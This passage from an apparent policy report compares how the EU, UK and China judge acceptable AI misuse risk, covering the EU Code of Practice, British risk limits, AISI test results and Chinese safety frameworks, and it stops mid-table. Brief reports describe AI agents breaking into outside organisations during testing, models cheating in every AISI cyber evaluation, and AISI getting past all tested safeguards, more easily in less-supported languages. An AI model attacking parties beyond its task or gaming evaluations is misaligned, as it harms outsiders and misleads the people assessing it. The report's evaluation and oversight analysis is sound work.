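Under the Code, signatories "will describe and justify" how they determine whether a risk is acceptable. Each company writes its own criterion and applies it. The Code sets no maximum probability, number of deaths or amount of damage. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. This criticism applies especially to risk acceptance, because two companies with the same test results and the same estimate of harm could make opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

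The drafters addressed this problem by making companies commit to a framework in advance. A company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy within five business days. If a model then exceeds a tier, the company can't quietly move the tier, because it must record and explain every change.

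This makes it harder to adjust a limit to fit an inconvenient result, but a company can still choose a lenient limit at the start or openly loosen it before the next release. Anthropic revised the higher biological threshold in its own policy two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and the Code would allow a similar change to a European framework if the company justified it.

Companies may still end up with similar limits. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on common elements of developers' existing safety policies. Most of those policies are American, so companies using the template could easily carry over the American novice with a science degree into their European filings. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, meant to help them apply the Code consistently, and the companies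 would have a part in choosing any common tiers that emerge there.

Each signatory also sets a "Security Goal", which "specifies the threat actors" that its security must stop from stealing or tampering with its models. These must include at least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. Under the Code, such a group has several months, a budget of up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company.

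That is a fuller profile than most of those Zhang found in company policies. But it describes someone who steals a model, and the Code has no comparable profile of someone who misuses one. The minimum also omits foreign intelligence services, so a company has to include them only if it expects them to attack. Developers in Warsaw and Lisbon might reasonably disagree about whether to expect that.

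A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This resembles a marginal risk argument, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. The exemption also means that a Chinese company can end a French company's security commitment for a particular model by releasing the weights of a more capable one.

### One assessment for 27 countries

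None of the chapter's ten commitments requires a company to analyse any country separately. The appendix on sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and the "vulnerability of the specific environment" that a model might affect. A company could examine these country by country, or it could describe a typical European hospital and a typical gang. The safety margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in testing and safeguards that fail, but the Code doesn't mention differences between places as a reason to widen it.

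Such differences exist even inside the EU. In May 2021 the Conti gang, which later attacked Costa Rica, forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide, and recovery took about four months. In August 2022, after removing a Soviet war monument, Estonia reported its heaviest wave of cyberattacks since 2007, but most Estonians noticed little. The Estonian attacks used a simpler method, flooding websites with traffic, so the two cases aren't a fair test of national defences. They do suggest that the country with the most determined enemies doesn't always suffer most. Medical capacity also varies, with Germany having roughly four times as many hospital beds per person as Sweden, which could matter a great deal after a biological attack.

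A single estimate can hide this. Suppose a model raises the success rate of ransomware attacks on hospitals from 2% to 3%.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 million | 1 million |
| Attempts per year | 400 | 100 |
| Loss per successful attack | €2 million | €12 million |
| Added harm per year | €8 million | €12 million |
| Added harm per person | €0.20 | €12 |

Country B faces fewer attacks but loses more in each, perhaps because its hospitals share one network and have poor backups. A company that combines the two countries finds €20 million of extra harm among 41 million people, or about €0.49 per person. Many people in A would find that figure tolerable, but the harm per person is 60 times as high in B as in A.

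The definition of systemic risk makes it easier to overlook a small country. Malta produces a little over 0.1% of the EU's output, so an attack that halved Maltese output would reduce the EU total by less than 0.1%. A company might conclude that this is not a significant impact on the Union market. The Maltese government could reply that the definition also covers effects on public health and safety, and that an attack that works in Malta would probably work elsewhere.

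EU countries share some defences, so an average European assessment should fit Malta better than Kenya. A court in one member state can issue a European Arrest Warrant for a hacker in another, and for serious computer crime the second country doesn't check whether its own law has the same offence. The EU also keeps common emergency stocks of medicines and equipment for CBRN attacks. These arrangements reduce differences in P and h, but they reduce differences in N much less, because hostile states choose their targets for political reasons.

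A national regulator that thinks the assessment fits its country badly has few ways to change it. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Estonia's regulator therefore can't use the Act to impose a stricter tier for models there, although the Act leaves national security to the member states.

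Local facts play a clearer part after a serious incident. Signatories have to tell the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, who was harmed and how the model contributed. They have two days to make a first report if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The company must also update its assessment if an incident undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Over time these reports could provide national figures for N and h, but only after the harm has occurred.

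### Using an assessment again

Companies release new versions of their models every few weeks, and the Code lets them skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have gone through the full process, with its report already submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must know the earlier model well, which in practice usually means having developed it, and must have no other reason to think that the earlier model's risks are unacceptable.

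The new model then has to match it in three respects:

- The company foresees no materially different scenario for the risk in question.
- Its scores on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability are no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

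If it passes, the company can skip outside evaluations for that risk. If the older model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another model to compare against or complete the work it skipped.

Accepting any model from before July 2025 lets a model nobody assessed under the Code serve as the standard. For biology, this is more defensible than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of about that time, but the trial provides no evidence about cyberattacks.

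All three conditions compare one model with another, not the places where people will use them. If the first assessment left out the weak backups in country B, the second will too. The condition about scenarios might still catch some changes of setting, such as when a company sells a model to a few German manufacturers and then offers its successor free to everyone in the EU.

The provision doesn't help a company that wants to use an American assessment in Europe. Signatories may refer to reports they have already sent to the AI Office, but the Code has no such rule for documents they filed in California. A company can still send the same text to the AI Office and to California if it meets both sets of requirements, as OpenAI tries to do with its combined framework. The test results can be identical, but the reasons for accepting the risk need to cover more in Europe, because harmful manipulation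 is on the EU's list and not in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may indicate what the rest of the world will expect of frontier developers. The European reports would be useful to a regulator in Nairobi, because companies have to tell the AI Office how large their safety margins are and under what foreseeable conditions their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The regulator could then check whether those conditions exist in Kenya. But the full reports go only to the AI Office. Companies publish a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove sensitive details.

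A company can redact its report to the AI Office if national security laws that apply to the company require it, so American law could limit what the Office learns about an American model.

### What the Commission can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

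The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out the procedure. Officials can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and can make the company switch off any logs that would show what they are testing. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, they can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding, before opening formal proceedings. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change considerably at Union level, so a change in one member state might not be enough.

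These powers don't settle what counts as acceptable risk. The Code is voluntary, so to fine a company that departs from it, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. If a company had followed its own criteria and the Commission thought them too lenient, officials would need to explain what level of risk the law allows. A few such decisions could define "acceptable" more clearly than the Code does.

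So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies with systemic-risk models about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), from the French financial site Boursorama, reports that dozens of companies received requests. In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

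Those break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, so this was not misuse in the usual sense. But the dispute also affects misuse, because a dishonest employee could use an unreleased model to plan an attack, perhaps before the company has added any safeguards. If the exclusion applies, the Commission might have no power to act against the company.

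The AI Office is also small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. National authorities would be the natural source of information about local attackers and hospitals, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office to contact about AI supervision.

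An order to withdraw a model would apply only to the EU market. Developers can establish a user's location fairly easily, unlike nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check in June. A developer could therefore obey the Commission and continue to offer the same model in Kenya, where no authority had judged whether its risk was acceptable.

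## The United Kingdom: numerical limits on tolerable risk and government testing of models

The British government has published figures for how much risk operators in hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, may impose on other people. The EU's AI rules leave companies to set such figures themselves. The British figures cover accidents, while the government scores deliberate attacks separately in a public register of national risks. Since 2023 it has also run the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what AI models can do.

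### Three regions of risk

British law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, the key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a rock fall killed a miner. The court held that an employer must weigh a risk against the trouble and expense of removing it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

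Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new barrier that cut this chance to 1 in 1,000,000 would prevent 1,000 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 0.009 deaths a year, or 0.27 over 30 years. If officials value each prevented death at £2 million, the barrier is worth £540,000. The operator would probably have to install it if it cost £1 million, since a cost of about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, but not if it cost £50 million.

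Officials added numerical boundaries to this test in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that the document defined three regions of risk. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of rules on major accidents at chemical sites.) Risk in the top region is unacceptable, and risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable. Risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

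The upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. The lower boundary is 1 in 1,000,000 for both groups.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) builds on these boundaries in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft applies the figures 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 to two measures. The first is the yearly chance that a particular person, on or off the site, dies because of radiation from an accident. The second is the yearly frequency of accidents at one facility that could give somebody off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts, which is enough to cause radiation sickness. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the boundaries are ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000 a year for each site.

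The risk to a country grows with the number of plants, even if each plant meets the limit. Ten plants that only just met the 1 in 10,000 limit would together have one such accident every 1,000 years on average, and a hundred plants would have one every century. A government that copied the British figure while planning a much larger nuclear industry would accept more risk than Britain does.

The boundaries have no legal force, but inspectors use them to decide where to concentrate. An old plant may exceed the upper boundary if its operator can make no reasonably practicable improvement in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down. If the estimated risk is below the lower boundary, inspectors check only that the estimate is credible. Operators may choose their own criteria, much as AI companies do under the European Code. However, nobody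 may run a nuclear plant without a licence from ONR, which compares each operator's evidence with boundaries that the operator did not set.

### Dutch and Chinese limits

The Netherlands and China also set numerical limits on the risk to people who live near hazardous plants, and both countries' limits are stricter on paper than Britain's.

| | Britain | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest yearly risk of death for neighbours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 at homes, schools and hospitals | about 1 in 3,300,000 at schools, hospitals and larger groups of homes near new plants |
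| Main variation | stricter advice on new building near plants | looser rules for less vulnerable buildings | 1 in 100,000 for a few isolated houses; looser limits near existing plants |
| Below the limit | operators must still reduce the risk where reasonably practicable | planners also consider accidents with many victims | a separate test for accidents with many victims, with three regions like Britain's |

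These figures measure slightly different things. The Dutch calculation is for a person who stands unprotected at one spot all year, whereas a British assessor may allow for the time people spend away or indoors. A British operator must also reduce the risk below 1 in 10,000 if a cheap precaution would do so. The difference between the Dutch and British limits is therefore smaller in practice than the factor of 100 in the table.

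British and Dutch limits also differ widely for accidents with many victims. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch guideline long used for such accidents set the limit at 10⁻³ ÷ N² a year, where N is the number of deaths. For 50 deaths, that gives 1 in 2,500,000, which is 500 times stricter, though local authorities could exceed the guideline if they gave reasons.

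Dutch officials based their limit of 1 in 1,000,000 on the yearly death rate of children aged 10 to 14, the age group least likely to die. That rate was about 1 in 10,000, and they decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1% to it. In a country where children of that age die five times as often, the same reasoning would allow a plant to add five times as much risk. A government that copied the Dutch reasoning could therefore set a different limit from one that copied the Dutch number.

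China's standard came into force in March 2019, the same month that an explosion at a chemical plant in Jiangsu killed 78 people. The company had been storing hazardous waste illegally. A calculation based on the plant's approved design would not have included that waste, so a strict limit protects people only if inspectors can find out what is on the site.

All three governments were judging similar physical hazards and had decades of accident records, but they chose different limits and different ways of calculating the risk. Agreement on AI misuse is likely to be harder, because the records are much more limited and the hazard includes people who are trying to cause harm.

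### Why accident rates don't apply to attacks

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because pumps fail by chance. If a reactor has two independent cooling systems and each fails to start once in 1,000 times, both fail once in 1,000,000 times. But an attacker who knows the design will disable both, so the probability that both fail, given an attack, may be close to 1. The engineers' figure also doesn't measure how often someone will attack.

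In 2017 attackers used malicious software, later called Triton, to get into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. That system shuts the plant down when something else goes wrong. The attackers apparently made a mistake, the plant shut down safely, and investigators found the software. If the attack had succeeded, the attackers could have caused an accident and disabled the protection against it at the same time.

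Attackers also respond to defences. A terrorist group may choose a shopping centre because a power station is well guarded, whereas a stronger sea wall doesn't make floods more frequent elsewhere. So N, P and h in the expected-harm formula all depend on what the defender does. Better security at one site can reduce the risk there by 90% but the national risk by much less.

ONR uses its numerical framework only for safety and has separate principles for security. The figures are based on industrial experience, and ONR wants operators to compare them with realistic estimates. There is no comparable experience of novices building weapons with a chatbot. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to adapt risk management from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI. Those methods can help a company set out its argument and decide in advance what risk it will accept, but they can't provide the frequency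 of attacks.

Some of the safety work carries over. Estimates of how far a toxic cloud would drift, or how many people a hospital could treat, are useful whether a valve broke or somebody opened it. However, an attacker can choose the worst wind direction or a day when the hospital is already full, so an average from accident studies may be too low.

### How the National Risk Register scores an attack

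The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, lists the most serious risks to the country. It is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 95 risks, including floods, pandemics, cyberattacks and attacks with CBRN weapons.

For each risk, officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of harm, such as harm to people, essential services and the economy. The most severe consequences drive the score.

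Officials also score the likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, describing an earlier edition, defines this as the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period. For attacks, officials judge the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. They now give attacks percentages on the same scale as floods. The 2017 edition put attacks on a separate chart and scored their "relative plausibility", which better conveyed how much of this is judgement.

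Officials still assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. The same likelihood score therefore represents a different yearly risk for each. A score of 4, for example, means a 5–25% chance over the whole period. That is roughly 1–6% a year for a pandemic, which the 2026 register puts in this band, but would be about 2.5–13% a year for an attack.

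A regulator can't calculate expected harm by multiplying the two scores. The scores describe one severe scenario, so they leave out the smaller and more frequent attacks that may do more damage in total. They also don't isolate the effect of AI. The UK government notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and lower the barrier to entry, but the score for a cyberattack covers attackers with and without AI.

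The scores are specific to Britain. *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, the Cabinet Office's online entry for an earlier edition, lists terrorists, hostile states and criminals as possible attackers, but says terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs. It adds that Britain has never had a large-scale CBRN attack. Britain's best-known smaller cases are the murder of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium in 2006 and the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. British authorities blamed the Russian state for both. These cases suggest an attacker with government laboratories, unlike the novice in American company policies. An assessor in Kenya would more naturally start with al-Shabaab, which killed 148 people at Garissa University in 2015, mostly with guns.

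The impact scores depend on British hospitals, power grids and stockpiles, and on the country's size. Earlier editions gave the top score to events that kill more than 1,000 people in the UK. A thousand deaths is about 1 in 69,000 of the UK population, which would be eight people in Malta.

Foreign officials also can't check the scores, since much of the intelligence behind them is secret and the public register omits some highly sensitive risks. They can copy the method, but they would need their own scenarios, experts and intelligence to use it. Even within England, the government relies on 38 local groups of emergency services and councils to plan for their own areas.

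### What AISI measures in biology

AISI tests models mostly by comparing them with people. It published its broadest set of biology results in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. On questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, biologists with doctorates scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. On a wider set of open-ended biology questions, the experts scored 38% and the best models scored about 60% higher.

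Such tests measure the model's own knowledge. To find out how much a model helps a person, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people would succeed with the internet alone. A model would raise a 5% success rate to about 20%, and a 50% rate to about 82%.

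AISI grades written protocols on a ten-point scale, on which a score below five means that something essential is missing, and has also tried out selected protocols in a real laboratory. It reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were likelier to succeed, though they may simply have been more determined. These results sound more alarming than those of the American trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few people finished the core tasks with or without a model, but AISI gives no success rates that would allow a direct comparison.

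AISI's work in biology has since moved beyond chatbots. In October 2026, AISI reported that developers of open-weight protein models can keep dangerous abilities out of the models by filtering the training data, but that further training might restore those abilities. That weakness would be the same in every country where people can download the model.

### What AISI measures in cybersecurity

AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a human would need. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, there are four levels:

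- "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security
- apprentice, with about one to three years' experience
- practitioner, with three to ten years
- expert, with more than ten.

The levels describe how difficult a task is. AISI doesn't specify what the attacker wants, how much money they have or which country's police are looking for them.

No model could complete expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured in hours of human work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, according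 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The next two leading models exceeded that trend.

Real attacks consist of many steps, so AISI also uses simulated networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview completed. AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

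With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made 22 independent attempts on such a network would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the earlier attempts.

Attempts are also getting cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, although that model didn't get as far. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

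These networks are easier targets than many real ones. They have no staff watching for intruders, the model starts with access to them, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The scores also need careful interpretation, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations.

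### Using British findings in another country

AISI's test results hold in any country, provided the version of the model and the testing conditions are the same. But a regulator in Nairobi might want to use six completions of "The Last Ones" in ten attempts to estimate P, the probability that an attack on a hospital succeeds. The regulator would need to know what share of the hospitals that criminals would target have networks like the simulated one. If the model never succeeds against better defences, P is 3% (0.05 × 0.6) when 5% of the targets resemble the simulation and 30% when half do.

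The gap of four to seven months between open and closed models is likewise the same everywhere. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre can publish advice within days, and many British organisations have staff to act on it. But a hospital that updates its computers once a year would benefit little from four months' notice.

Findings about safeguards transfer less easily than findings about ability. By December 2025 AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI warns that a model may be easier to misuse in a language that its monitoring software doesn't support, so safeguards that take seven hours to get past in English might take much less time in Swahili. This is one reason several governments have tested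 models together in different languages.

In these results, AISI compares models with human experts and with one another, without judging whether a risk is acceptable. It has no equivalent of ONR's figure of 1 in 10,000. AISI staff also help run the secretariat of the international report by Bengio and colleagues, which has a Kenyan representative on its advisory panel and makes no policy recommendations. Britain can therefore share its technical findings widely without asking other countries to accept British views on risk.

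Other governments can repeat some of the tests by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on their own simulated network with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. They would need a secure place to do it, since agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. For closed models, they depend much more on the companies. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. A regulator in Nairobi with an ordinary account would be testing the safeguards as well, and couldn't tell from a refusal how capable the model was.

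## China: thresholds that depend on attackers, setting and resilience

Most of the strongest models that a foreign regulator can download and test are Chinese, so Chinese judgements about misuse matter well beyond China. The state's binding rules mainly cover the content that public AI services produce, while voluntary guidance from a standards committee under the internet regulator also covers weapons and cyberattacks. Research institutes propose thresholds for dangerous models, and companies decide when to release their models. In November 2026 a safety organisation and a model developer jointly proposed that thresholds should depend on how well the society receiving a model could cope with its misuse.

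### What the state requires

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and hold companies responsible for the content their public services produce. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

In 2024 the standards committee TC260 set a pass mark for these services. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The European Code of Practice has no such numerical criterion. A pass mark of this kind suits harms that grow with the number of bad answers, such as insults or propaganda, but it would work poorly for weapons because an attacker can repeat a question. If a model gave a dangerous answer one time in ten, independently each time, someone who asked ten times would have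 a 65% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, the safety organisation behind the November proposal. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, did not rush to add more binding law after its generative AI rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC has instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly guidance.

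### How TC260 describes attackers and grades risks

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024, followed by version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

In version 2.0, TC260 warned that "extremist groups and terrorists" might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from AI systems that look up documents before answering. This describes attackers by motive, whereas American companies describe them mainly by skill. An assessor needs to know both, because motive affects N, the number of attempts, and skill affects P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A tester could not recruit people to stand in for the attackers in version 2.0, because the committee's label doesn't specify their education, budget or time. In version 1.0 the committee had warned about non-experts, who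 are closer to the novices that American companies describe.

Countries also define "extremist" differently. Regulations that Xinjiang's government adopted in 2017 list an "abnormal" beard and a refusal to watch state television as signs of extremism. A foreign regulator who used the Chinese category could therefore count people with no interest in weapons as likely attackers.

Version 2.0 listed weapons knowledge among nearly thirty risks, alongside harmful content, job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. To address it, TC260 proposed keeping sensitive data about weapons out of training. TC260 also warned that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposed little in response beyond closer assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer called that response unsatisfying and expected content control to remain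 the priority.

Other official documents suggest that concern about weapons has grown. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* notes that an arms control white paper mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals, but not cyberattacks or other weapons that AI might assist. In September 2026, the newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology.

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by three factors: the setting in which people use an AI system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. There are five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Version 3.0 kept the three factors.

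Suppose a school uses a model to help with homework and a provincial grid operator uses the same model to balance electricity supply. The grid operator's system would get a higher grade because a failure or an attack there could do much more damage. In the expected-harm formula, the setting and the scale of use mostly affect h, and intelligence affects P. None of the three factors measures how many people want to attack or whether the police could stop them.

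Other countries can use this method more readily than its results. Kenyan officials, for example, can ask the same three questions about a system in Kenya and give it their own grade. However, answering the questions requires knowing how people will use the system, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know that on the day of release.

### What changed in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate categories for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for robots and other machines that AI controls, and for AI's effect on cybersecurity. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents. TC260 warns that attackers can now mount complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, so their own skill matters less. It adds that AI's uneven development is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. It doesn't say between whom,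 but countries with few defenders would presumably lose most.

TC260 finds faults in both open and closed models. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards, and users can't adjust them. With an open model, users may remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a danger to the supply of chips and software, so a measure that American officials take to prevent misuse is itself a risk in the Chinese framework.

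Version 3.0 has no legal force of its own. In *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), a China Daily interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write it, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But an official from a CAC technical centre concedes that China still lacks routine specialist tests of safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's 央广网.

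Some of this guidance may become binding later. TC260 published a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. A foreign regulator can therefore use the framework to see what Chinese rules may later require, but can't assume that a Chinese company has followed it.

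### Judging environment, attacker and capability together

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI have developed a voluntary method aimed at the most capable models. They published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. An assessor considers three dimensions:

- The **deployment environment** is where people use the model and under what constraints, including local regulation, infrastructure and oversight.
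- The **threat source** is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. It may be a criminal, but also a human error or the model's own behaviour.
- The **enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Assessors pay most attention to abilities without which an attack would fail.

When a bank's security staff use an isolated test network to run a model that is good at finding software flaws, the threat source is small and the environment is tightly controlled. Both dimensions get worse if a company offers the same model to anonymous users, even though its capability hasn't changed.

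The dimensions overlap with the factors in the expected-harm formula, but the assessor judges them together instead of multiplying them. Assessors can therefore use the method when nobody has figures for the number of attackers. However, two assessors who disagree may have trouble finding out why, whereas two people using the formula can compare their values for N, P and h.

A "red line" is an outcome the framework treats as intolerable, and a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, development or release should stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the companion document from November,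 states that version 2.0 has specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

### The test of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025 in an early application of the method, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Thirteen were open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

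No model crossed a red line. All 18 stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they could shift the opinions of people or other models. The laboratory also put most models in the green zone for risks that don't require a malicious user, such as a model copying itself to other computers.

The result for biology and chemistry was less definite. Testers measured the models' ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, their knowledge of hazardous substances and their refusal of dangerous questions. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, but said it would need detailed threat modelling to make a stronger claim. It had evidence about capability but too little about who would use that capability and where. Its overall conclusions also did not distinguish between countries, even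 though the deployment environment is one of the three dimensions.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a later edition under the same title. It covered 13 newer models and updated five areas, but not biology or chemistry. They added 17 cyberattack scenarios, for a total of 32 simulated environments. On a separate set of hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes.

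That limit no longer holds, because Mythos Preview and the open-weight Kimi K3 have both completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack. In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A regulator who still relied on the green rating of July 2025 would be using an assessment of models that attackers no longer need, because more capable ones are available.

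### Lower thresholds for open-weight models

In version 2.0 of the framework, a developer manages yellow-zone risks by checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people use the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all three. Concordia AI therefore wrote the November framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM series of open-weight models. The November framework's recommendations are stricter for open models than for closed ones, even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release and the document starts from the benefits of openness, such as cheaper access and models that people can adapt to neglected languages.

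Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of user who might misuse an open model:

| Type | What they can do |
|---|---|
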